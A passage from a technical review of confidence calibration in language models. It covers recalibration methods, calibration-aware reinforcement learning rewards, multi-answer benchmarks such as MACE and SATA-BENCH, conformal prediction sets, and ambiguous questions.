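c′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−L / T))

The best T in the example is about 3.0, which gives confidences of 0.67 and 0.57. A single parameter can't fit both levels exactly, but it is unlikely to overfit a small set of graded answers. This version never moves a confidence across 0.5, so it can't repair a model whose answers at 0.9 confidence are right 30% of the time. Platt scaling can, because B shifts the whole curve.

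| Correction | 0.9 becomes | 0.7 becomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.270 | 0.60 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.233 | 0.60 |
| Platt scaling | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |
| Histogram binning | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |

The zeros only show that the functions fit the answers used to choose them. A fair test needs graded answers that were not used in the fit.

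AUROC stays at 0.60 because a strictly increasing function doesn't change the order of the confidences. Readers can use this kind of recalibration to learn how far to trust "90%", but not to pick out the wrong answers among those marked "90%".

Histogram binning is an exception to this rule because it can reverse the order of two bins if the one with higher confidence has lower accuracy, and it creates ties within each bin. Temperature scaling can also change the order of answers to different questions when an evaluator applies it to the scores of several options, as Guo and colleagues did, because the result then depends on the rejected options. With T = 2, a top probability of 0.6 becomes 0.55 if one other option has the remaining 0.4, but 0.41 if three others share it equally.

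### When the questions change

A fitted function describes how often answers with a given confidence were right on the graded questions. Suppose it corrects a confidence of 0.90 to 0.70. If users ask easier questions, on which answers with confidence 0.90 are right 92% of the time, the original confidence is off by 0.02 and the corrected one by 0.22, so recalibration has made the model's calibration worse. On harder questions, where those answers are right 30% of the time, the correction helps but leaves the model overconfident by 0.40. Such shifts are to be expected because a model's confidence usually changes less than its accuracy as questions get harder.

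A more elaborate correction can also work less well on other kinds of questions. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model to read a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's maths solutions and estimate whether each was right. The estimates had an ECE of 0.10 on maths tests but 0.33 on five other sets of questions. A simple probe on the first model's activations had an ECE of 0.13 on the maths tests and 0.30 on the other sets.

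### Correcting confidence within groups

One response is to fit a separate correction for each kind of question, because two topics can share a confidence of 0.8 but differ in accuracy, as in the example from Manggala and colleagues. The simpler of their two algorithms runs histogram binning separately within each group of similar question-answer pairs. The other first fits a Platt-like curve with a separate slope and intercept for each group, but pulls these towards the values for all groups together, so the estimates for a group with few graded answers also draw on data from the others. It then applies binning to the fitted values.

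Their guarantee limits the gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin of every group at once. With probability at least 1 − α, no gap is larger than

ε = √[ln(2N / (bα)) / (2(b − 1))] + ν

Here N is the number of graded answers, b is the smallest number in any bin, and ν allows for errors in the grades. The guarantee holds for any mix of questions, as long as new questions come from the same mix, but it requires many graded answers. With 5,000 perfectly graded answers, at least 400 per bin and a 5% chance of failure, ε is 0.09. The minimum of 400 per bin allows at most 12 bins, or four groups with three confidence levels each.

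On MMLU, the average gap within groups between a Mistral model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.64. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.26, and the group-wise algorithm with shared information reduced it to 0.15. The gain in selective answering is less certain. Manggala and colleagues measured it by averaging the accuracy of answers above each confidence threshold from 0 to 1, and the score rose from 0.255 to 0.306. But Platt scaling halved the score to 0.126, although it normally leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The score must therefore depend on how high the confidences are as well as how well they rank the answers.

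These groups don't overlap, but a question can be about mathematics and also require only high-school knowledge. *Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group, even when the groups overlap. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) form the groups by clustering similar prompts or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it is ambiguous.

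The basic algorithm rounds the confidences to a grid and finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the squared calibration error. It shifts those confidences by the gap between their average and the accuracy of the answers, then repeats the search. Correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it, but each shift lowers the Brier score, so the process must end. It takes fewer than 4/α² rounds, where α is now the evaluator's chosen tolerance. At the end, the average squared gap within each group is less than α divided by the group's share of the answers. With α = 0.01, a group containing half the answers has a limit of 0.02, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.14. For a group containing 5% of them, the limit guarantees very little, because it is 0.2, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.45.

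The basic algorithm overfitted because many of its corrections relied on very few answers. Detommaso and colleagues changed it to correct larger sets of answers, use Platt-like curves instead of constant shifts, and stop when the Brier score on separate answers no longer improved. They tested it on P(True) scores from four open models of up to 13 billion parameters. The squared calibration error, averaged over 16 subject areas of MMLU, fell from 0.091 to 0.023. Ordinary Platt-like scaling, which ignores groups, reduced it to 0.027, so most of the improvement didn't require groups.

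The advantage over ordinary scaling looks much bigger in Manggala and colleagues' results, partly because they measured error on the same groups they had fitted corrections for. Detommaso and colleagues used MMLU's own subject labels, which is a harder test and closer to what a user interested in law or medicine would notice. They also warn that their guarantees cover only prompts like those in the graded set.

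### Early training for stated confidence

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) was the first published demonstration that training could produce calibrated stated confidence. Lin and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with the model's own answer and a confidence equal to its accuracy on that type of problem. This target is crude. Lin and colleagues note that the easy problem 10 × 10 would get a low confidence because GPT-3 fails at most multiplications of two-digit numbers.

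They then tested GPT-3 on unfamiliar types of problem, and the training carried over only in part. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its Brier score was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for giving every answer the same confidence. But GPT-3 was underconfident on these questions, because its median accuracy across problem types was 65%, compared with 21% in training. On multiplication and division, its score was 0.155, no better than the 0.153 for constant confidence.

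### Why rewards for correct answers encourage guessing

Later researchers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward for questions with a known answer is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model's best guess has a chance p of being right. The expected rewards are

guessing: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

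"I don't know": 0

If a test scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, a model raises its expected score by guessing, even with a 1% chance of being right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models still guess when uncertain after post-training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who wants a high score on these tests therefore has reason to train models that always guess.

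"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the instructions for each test state a confidence threshold t, and that graders deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than t, by the same calculation as for the SimpleQA scoring rule. Stating the threshold lets a single model do well at every level of caution, because it can adjust its answers to the penalty for a mistake.

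If the model also states its confidence as a number q, its expected reward is still p, whatever q is, so the reward neither favours nor discourages exaggeration. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, a model trained with this reward had an accuracy of 0.63 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with this accuracy that claimed to be certain of every answer would get the same figures.

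### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only if q equals p, so the expected reward is highest when the model reports its actual chance of being right. That reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, reporting 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. Guessing when unsure still increases the expected reward, but so does reporting the uncertainty accurately.

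Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the Brier penalty were the whole reward, an honest report of confidence in that same answer would score −0.24 on average, while a model could score a perfect 0 by writing an absurd answer and giving it a confidence of 0. The logarithmic score has the same flaw even when combined with a reward for correctness. An honest report of 0.5 would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, again less than a deliberate mistake. Increasing the reward for correctness doesn't solve this completely, because a deliberate mistake will still score higher than an honest answer if p is low enough. Combining the reward for correctness with the Brier penalty avoids the problem because the penalty is never more than 1.

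Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They often removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the training would include questions the model couldn't answer reliably. The table compares the resulting model with the untrained model, a model trained on correctness alone, and that correctness-trained model with a separate classifier to estimate its confidence. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets, including TriviaQA, SimpleQA and maths tests.

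| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

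The Brier term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. It also improved AUROC, which an increasing correction function can't do. The correctness reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE got worse.

In these experiments, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only on correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

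Results for maths were weaker. After training on 15,000 maths problems, the model with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.10 on maths tests, the same as the separate classifier, but its AUROC was only 0.67 against the classifier's 0.78. Brief preliminary training on uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 raised AUROC to 0.78 and reduced ECE on unrelated questions from 0.25 to 0.18, but lowered accuracy on those questions from 51% to 44%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* suggests that this preliminary training made the model lose some of its knowledge.

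A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the reward of correctness minus a Brier penalty but uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Better confidence estimates after training don't show whether a model has learned to recognise when it doesn't know something or has learned only which topics it tends to get wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tried to separate these possibilities with ten small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families.

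The models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, from medical exams, and from a collection of arithmetic problems. Two quantities describe each model's response to a question. One is the probability it gives to the correct option, which is its expected accuracy on that question. The other is how concentrated its probabilities are:

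concentration = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Concentration is 0 if all the options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability. With four options, a model that gives 0.97 to one and 0.01 to each of the others has a concentration of 0.88. Its concentration is the same whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

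Yax and colleagues trained each model, together with a probe on its final activations, to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. They tested on whole topics that they had kept out of training. The correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training and 0.73 for the probe's predictions after training. This comparison mixes the effect of training with the switch from a written number to a probe, but the improvement appeared in every model and on every dataset.

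On the medical questions, the model had mostly learned to predict concentration. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, predictions correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high predictions for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower. On arithmetic, predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84).

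The likely reason is that the arithmetic test closely resembled the training questions. The test topic was multiplication by a single digit, and training had included easy addition and harder multiplication. The medical test topics, such as ophthalmology, were further from the training set. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine questions, the models' predictions also followed concentration more closely than accuracy.

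The same pattern appeared among individual questions. The researchers measured how much each of 38,581 test questions differed from the most similar training questions. The greater the difference, the closer the predictions were to concentration and the further they were from accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so this difference explains about a quarter of the variation.

The two abilities also developed at different times. On the science and medical questions, the predictions followed concentration early in training. Later they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test topics. The models had apparently learned how well they did on particular questions and closely related ones.

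A probe on the final activations might just read the option probabilities, which the model computes from those activations, so Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation between its predictions and accuracy fell to 0.55, but the predictions still followed concentration, and the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared. Concentration therefore seems to be available well before the model produces its answer.

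These results suggest that training won't generally teach a model to notice errors it makes consistently. A firmly held false belief produces the same concentrated probabilities as knowledge does, so the model can tell them apart only if graded answers to similar questions have exposed the mistake. Checking whether repeated samples agree misses these errors too. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran a small test on 100 TriviaQA questions and found that three further samples all agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight.

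The same test gives weak evidence that models have some information about their own accuracy that sample agreement misses. Stated confidence, without special training, had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for sample agreement. But three samples give only a very rough measure of how concentrated a model's answers are, and 17 errors are too few for a firm conclusion.

Damani and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of wider generalisation. Training on HotpotQA raised average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.68 on six unrelated question sets, which a model could hardly achieve by memorising its accuracy on familiar topics. Their model also reasoned before giving its confidence, which may have exposed uncertainty that the models in the Yax experiment had no chance to detect. Still, its ECE on those sets was 0.21, seven times as high as on HotpotQA. The averages also don't separate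 mistakes that the model repeats every time from those that vary between samples, so better use of concentration alone could account for the gain.

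## Questions with several correct answers

Suppose someone asks a model to name a medicine for a headache. Out of 20 sampled replies, 12 name ibuprofen, 6 name acetaminophen and 2 are wrong. Although 90% of the replies are correct, confidence based on sample agreement is only 0.6 for ibuprofen and 0.3 for acetaminophen. Wang and colleagues point out that agreement looks just as low when a model's samples are a mix of right and wrong answers.

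Some replies might say "paracetamol", which is another name for acetaminophen. A program that compared only the words would count it as a separate answer, but grouping the replies by meaning fixes this. Grouping can't merge ibuprofen with acetaminophen, because they are different drugs, even though both are correct answers. If the answer key lists only ibuprofen, it adds a further error. Measured accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and ibuprofen's confidence of 0.6 looks perfectly calibrated, as in the example of John Lennon's Rolls-Royce.

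A clear question can have more than one right answer. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) gives the example "What are the renewable energy sources?" When a question has several acceptable answers because its meaning is unclear, the user can say what they meant, but no clarification will narrow down the answers to this one.

### How MACE varies the number of right answers

Most question-answering datasets are a poor test of this problem. TriviaQA and Natural Questions mainly ask for a single answer. Some older sets have questions with several answers, but they take their answer keys from databases that omit many true facts, so a grader would reject some right answers. Wang and colleagues therefore built MACE (Multi-Answer Confidence Estimation), a set of 12,000 questions with exactly 1, 2, 4 or 6 right answers. It has 500 questions for each answer count in each of six domains: award winners,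 holders of political offices, administrative divisions of countries, types of number such as primes, rivers, and languages.

A typical question asks the model to name one person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the rest of the wording. The river and language questions instead add correct answers by listing more alternatives, as in "name one country through which river A, B or C flows".

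The facts in all but the number questions come from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. The researchers kept only entries that were likely to be complete. For example, they required awards to have one winner a year and no missing years, and dropped rivers and languages linked to more than six countries. Two people then checked each remaining entry for errors and missing answers. Their agreement was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This screening makes MACE's answer keys unusually trustworthy, but limits the questions to well-documented facts.

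Wang and colleagues describe the questions within a domain as equally difficult, which is true of their wording. But a wider range of years or a second river gives the model more ways to be right, so accuracy should rise with the number of correct answers even if the model knows no more about the subject.

They tested 15 ways of obtaining confidence on nine models from 2024: four sizes of Qwen2.5, two of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. GPT-4o also graded the answers and decided which replies meant the same thing. On a sample of 300 of these judgments, it agreed with two human checkers almost as closely as the checkers agreed with each other.

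### Accuracy rises while agreement falls

The table shows average accuracy and confidence for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent, by the number of right answers.

| | One | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Sample agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Stated confidence, several guesses | 81.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
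| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Perplexity | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |

As the number of right answers increases from one to six, accuracy rises by 13.7 points and agreement among sampled replies falls by 15.4. Agreement is 3 points above accuracy on questions with one right answer and 26 points below it on questions with six. The size of the gap depends partly on the sampling temperature, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on replies generated at temperature 0 but agreement on 20 replies sampled at temperature 1, where replies vary more. A lower sampling temperature would have raised agreement without affecting accuracy.

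The paper describes the problem as a systematic underestimation of confidence. Its figures support that description for sample agreement but not for every method. Stated confidence with one guess stays far above accuracy, although on average the gap shrinks from 47 points on questions with one right answer to 31 on questions with six. For P(True), the gap shrinks from 31 points to 14. Both gaps shrink because accuracy rises while confidence hardly changes, not because the model judges its answers better.

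Asking for several guesses produces a much steeper fall, from 82% to 57%. Tian and colleagues found that the same request improved GPT-3.5's calibration on science questions with one right answer. When several answers are right, the model may be dividing its confidence among them as if only one could be correct.

Confidence can fall even when a method uses only one reply. Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, so a model that has to name one winner can begin with "Martin" or "Frederick", and it must split its probability between them. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token, which shows how widely the model spreads its probability across possible first tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, entropy rose from 1.22 with one right answer to 1.68 with six. Spreading probability in this way lowers the probability of whichever reply the model writes, and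 with it any confidence computed from that probability.

P(True) avoids this competition because the model judges one proposed answer at a time. As the number of correct answers increased, GPT-4o's average P(True) rose from 64% to 70%, while its sample agreement fell from 70% to 53%. P(True) also rose for GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it fell or stayed level for the other five models.

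### Why agreement falls more in larger models

Sample agreement fell more in the larger model of each family. It fell by 15.4 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 5.6 in Llama 3.1 8B, by 17.5 in GPT-4o and 3.6 in GPT-4o mini, and by 5.6 in Qwen2.5 72B and 1.2 in Qwen2.5 7B.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to broader knowledge. If a question about an award covers several years, a model that has learned six of the winners can give a different name each time, so its answers agree less often than those of a model that has learned only one and keeps repeating it. As evidence, the researchers counted the different answers to which each model gave substantial probability. Larger models had more of them, and the gap widened as the number of correct answers grew.

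This count includes wrong answers, so it doesn't measure knowledge directly. If having a larger number of likely answers lowers agreement, the two should also be negatively correlated. On questions with six right answers, the correlation was −0.68 for GPT-4o, but −0.06 for Llama 3.1 70B and +0.37 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Even a strong negative correlation would be partly arithmetic, since each additional likely answer leaves less probability for the most common one. The explanation is plausible, but a better test would count only the different right answers each model gives.

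Model size can't be the only cause. Agreement fell no more in Qwen2.5 72B than in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and it fell by only 7.9 points in DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than either.

### The damage to ranking

A system that receives all kinds of questions needs to compare confidence across them. Suppose it gives a right answer with agreement 0.3 to a question that has six right answers, and a wrong answer with agreement 0.5 to a question that has only one right answer. If it uses agreement as its confidence and withholds the least confident answers first, it will withhold the right answer before the wrong one.

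For Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC of sample agreement fell from 0.802 on questions with one right answer to 0.753 on an equal mixture of questions with one, two, four and six right answers. AUROC also fell for most other methods, including those whose average confidence had moved closer to accuracy. It fell from 0.584 to 0.558 for stated confidence and from 0.809 to 0.738 for perplexity.

P(True) fell from 0.729 to 0.667, a bigger drop than for sample agreement. For P(True), the model judges answers one at a time, so right answers don't compete for probability. Splitting probability among them therefore can't explain all of the decline. P(True) may be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when a question has several right answers.

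MACE probably overstates how much the number of correct answers matters in ordinary use, because three quarters of its questions have more than one. The questions also follow a few fixed templates, all in English. Wang and colleagues chose the templates to isolate the effect of the number of answers, and they list the lack of natural phrasing as a limitation. MACE is good evidence that the effect exists in models from 2024, but not of how large it is for real users or in today's leading models.

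### Semantic Confidence Aggregation

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, *Semantic Confidence Aggregation*, adds up the probabilities of the sampled replies instead of relying on the most common answer. In its full form, the method groups replies by meaning and drops groups with a low total. Skipping both steps worked equally well, which leaves a very simple formula:

total = p(s₁) + p(s₂) + … + p(s₂₀)

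Here p(sᵢ) is the sequence probability of the i-th reply. On the full mixture, this total had an AUROC of 0.767 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.753 for sample agreement, a small but statistically significant difference. Semantic Confidence Aggregation still fell by 3.8 points from the single-answer questions to the mixture, compared with 4.9 for sample agreement, so it avoided only a small part of the drop.

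The method had the best AUROC on the mixture for five of the six models Wang and colleagues tested. The exception was Qwen2.5 32B, for which P(True) scored 0.770 and the total 0.738. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, sample agreement scored higher than the total, 0.780 to 0.756. The method also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with systems that provide only text.

The paper presents these results as improved calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination. Like semantic entropy, the total can't be calibrated as it stands because it isn't a probability. A reply that the model gives 12 times counts 12 times. In the headache example, suppose that the two wrong replies are identical and that each reply's probability equals its share of the sample. The total is then

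12 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 9.2.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that totals can exceed 1, and about 10% of their groups of matching replies reached 1 or more on their own.

The repeated counting also means that the method doesn't remove the effect of splitting. A reply with probability p should appear about 20p times in 20 samples, and it adds p each time. The expected total is therefore

20 × Σ p(s)², summed over all possible replies s.

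The sum in this expression is the chance that two random replies are identical, so the total measures how much the replies agree. The total would be 16.4 if the model gave ibuprofen the whole 0.9, but it drops to 9.2 when the model splits that probability between two drugs, although the model is right equally often in both cases.

The total would also be 9.2 if acetaminophen were a wrong answer, because the formula doesn't depend on which replies are correct. The method therefore doesn't solve the original problem of distinguishing a model that alternates between two right answers from one that alternates between a right and a wrong answer. Its small advantage over sample agreement probably comes from the token probabilities, which are more detailed than a count of 20 replies.

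Counting each distinct reply only once would keep the total from exceeding 1. But the total in the headache example would then be 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1, again regardless of which answers are right.

Finally, each question has only one total, so a reader who gets one of the two wrong replies sees the same 9.2 as a reader who gets "ibuprofen".

### Asking for all the answers

A model that knows several correct answers to a question may vary its answer when asked for only one, but it can give the same complete list every time when asked for all of them. Yang and colleagues tested asking for all the answers with 2,042 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common sense, such as who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent* in 2007 (Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden).

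When a model is asked to list every correct answer, its confidence can be measured by sampling five lists per question and checking how well they match. Averaged over five models, including GPT-4, this agreement had an AUROC of 0.781, almost the same as the 0.787 for comparable questions with one answer. The AUROC of first-token entropy, a confidence measure based on token probabilities, fell more, from 0.664 to 0.612 averaged over six open models. Agreement between samples therefore remains useful when several answers are right, as long as the model has to give them all.

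However, Yang and colleagues mainly scored *precision*, the share of listed answers that are right. A list that names only one of the three judges has perfect precision, so high confidence of this kind doesn't mean the list is complete.

Models often fail to find every right option in *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,604 "select all that apply" questions on subjects including law, biomedicine and news. Each question has at least two right options. The best of 27 models, OpenAI's o3, chose exactly the right options on 41.8% of the questions, although 87.5% of the options it chose were right. An exact match is a demanding standard, because a model that judged each of eight options independently with 90% accuracy would get all eight right only 43% of the time.

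Most models chose too few options, and the shortfall grew with the number of correct options. Llama 3.1 70B had one of the highest precision scores, 89.6%, but it left out about one option per question on average and matched the answer key exactly only 17.9% of the time. When Xu and colleagues told three models how many options were correct, average exact matches rose from 33% to 54%, so the models could evidently identify more correct options than they had selected. Xu and colleagues suspect that models stop too early because they are trained and tested on questions with a single correct answer.

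The method used to read a model's choices can by itself cause the model to select too few options. For some of the smaller models, Xu and colleagues took the probabilities of the option letters and selected every letter above a fitted threshold. A higher probability for one letter leaves less for the others, so a strong preference for one right option can push another below the threshold. Qwen2.5 14B, tested this way, chose 2.2 options too few on average and got only 6% of the questions exactly right.

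When a question has several correct answers, each option should get its own confidence, and these confidences need not add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the sum of a model's stated confidences in four options with an ideal of 100%, which is correct for their questions because only one option can be right. If three options are right, the confidences of a model that can identify all three should add up to close to 300%.

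### Confidence for a set of answers

A set of answers can have its own confidence, but that number needs a definition. It could be the chance that at least one answer is right, that all of them are, or that the set includes every correct answer. If a model has a confidence of 0.9 in ibuprofen and 0.8 in acetaminophen, and whether one is right is independent of whether the other is, the chance that at least one is right is 0.98 and the chance that both are is 0.72. Neither number reflects whether aspirin should also be on the list.

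Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. They extended the reward that Damani and colleagues had used for single answers:

reward = number of right answers − ⅓ Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty treats each answer separately, so the model can be confident in all three.

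To get one confidence for the whole set, Puri and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one answer is right. If only one answer can be right, they add the three confidences. If several can be right, they use

set confidence = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃).

In one of their examples, the model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.4, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.3 each. The confidence that at least one of the three is right is 1.0 if exactly one diagnosis can be right, but 0.71 if several can. The formula for several right answers assumes the three are right or wrong independently, which is doubtful for diagnoses based on the same symptoms. If the diagnoses tended to be right for the same patients, the true chance that at least one is right could be as low as 0.4.

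Training with the calibration penalty worked well on a medical test where any diagnosis that is plausible given the symptoms counts as right. The ECE of the set confidence was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give three answers without the penalty. However, the first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give a single answer with its confidence.

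The results were much worse on HotpotQA questions with one right answer and some of the necessary information removed. The three answers included the right one only 27% of the time, and the set confidence had an ECE of 0.44. The first answer was also less well calibrated than the single-answer model's, with an ECE of 0.31 against 0.13. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if one of its guesses had to be right. To be well calibrated, the totals should have averaged about 0.27. They can't all have been 1, because an ECE of 0.44 means that their average was at most 0.44 above that, or 0.71.

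### Sets with a guaranteed error rate

*Conformal prediction* returns as many answers as needed to meet a target error rate. An evaluator takes 999 questions with known answers and scores the model's doubt about each right answer, for example as 1 minus its sample agreement. For a target of 10%, the threshold is the 900th-lowest score. For a new question, the system returns every sampled answer that scores no higher than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the system would keep ibuprofen (0.4) and acetaminophen (0.7) for the headache question and drop an answer given by two of the 20 replies (0.9).

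If the new questions come from the same mix as the graded ones, a right answer meets the threshold at least 90% of the time. The 90% is an average over questions, so the rate can be much lower for a particular topic. The guarantee only requires the set to contain at least one acceptable answer. A set with one right answer and nine wrong ones satisfies it, as does a set that leaves out five of six right answers.

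Open questions add another difficulty, because a system can only return answers that the model has produced. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that earlier methods assumed the samples would always include an acceptable answer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, drop that assumption and separate the two ways in which a set can fail:

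P(failure) = P(no right answer sampled) + P(right answers all removed, given that one was sampled) × P(one sampled)

They estimate the first term by counting how often it happens on graded questions, and limit the second with a conformal threshold. Limiting the second requires the extra assumption that the model's uncertainty about the answers in the key resembles its uncertainty about the acceptable answers it samples.

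With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 13.5% of questions had no acceptable answer among five samples, and 7.6% had none among 20. If the threshold wrongly removes all the acceptable answers in up to 10% of the remaining cases, the total failure rate with 20 samples can reach about 17%. These figures depend heavily on how closely an answer must match the reference answer. When Hu and colleagues lowered the required similarity from 0.7 to 0.5, the share with no acceptable answer among 20 samples fell from 7.6% to 0.4%. The model's answers had not improved, and the looser rule may have accepted some wrong ones.

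On harder questions, a model's samples may include the right answer too rarely for the sets to reach their target. If the samples include it for only 40% of questions, no threshold can produce sets that contain it 90% of the time. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) reports experiments on 30 combinations of models and datasets, in which the sets contained the reference answer 65% of the time on average. A small classifier given only the question could partly predict when the samples would include that answer. On the questions it selected, the average rose to 74%.

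Azizi checks each set against one reference answer, so a good set can also count as a miss if the key is incomplete. South Africa has three capitals, one for each branch of government. If the key lists only Pretoria, a set containing only Cape Town and Bloemfontein counts as a miss, although either could be what the user wanted.

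## Ambiguous questions and when to ask back

A model may fail to answer a user correctly because it doesn't know the answer or because it doesn't know what the user is asking. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Someone who asks for any headache medicine would accept several answers, but a user with one film in mind would consider the answer for the other film wrong, and could name the film in a few words.

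### Adding up the readings

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, write the probability of an answer as a sum over the possible readings of the question:

P(answer given question) = Σ P(reading given question) × P(answer given reading)

Suppose a model gives the 1967 film a probability of 0.6 and the 2016 film 0.4. For either film, it gives the right actor 0.95 and some third name 0.05. Then

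P(Holloway) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.57

P(Johansson) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38

The model can give the correct answer for either film almost every time, but its confidence that the user wants "Holloway" is only 0.57. Another model, asked explicitly about the 1967 film, might give the same three probabilities because it confuses the two casts. Asking which film the user means would raise the first model's confidence to 0.95 but leave the second's unchanged.

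The spread of the answers is the same in these two cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar limit for clear questions with several right answers. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) proposes having the model answer several clarified versions of the question and measuring how much the answers differ between versions. In the example, the entropy of the answers is 0.84 for both models. When the question specifies the film, the entropy falls to 0.20 for the first model, so 0.64 comes from the ambiguity. For the second model it stays at 0.84, so none of it comes from the ambiguity.

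The sum gives the right confidence only if an answer must fit the reading the user meant. If a grader accepts the answer to any reading, "Holloway" has a 0.95 chance of passing, so a confidence of 0.57 is far too low.

### Sampling on clear and ambiguous questions

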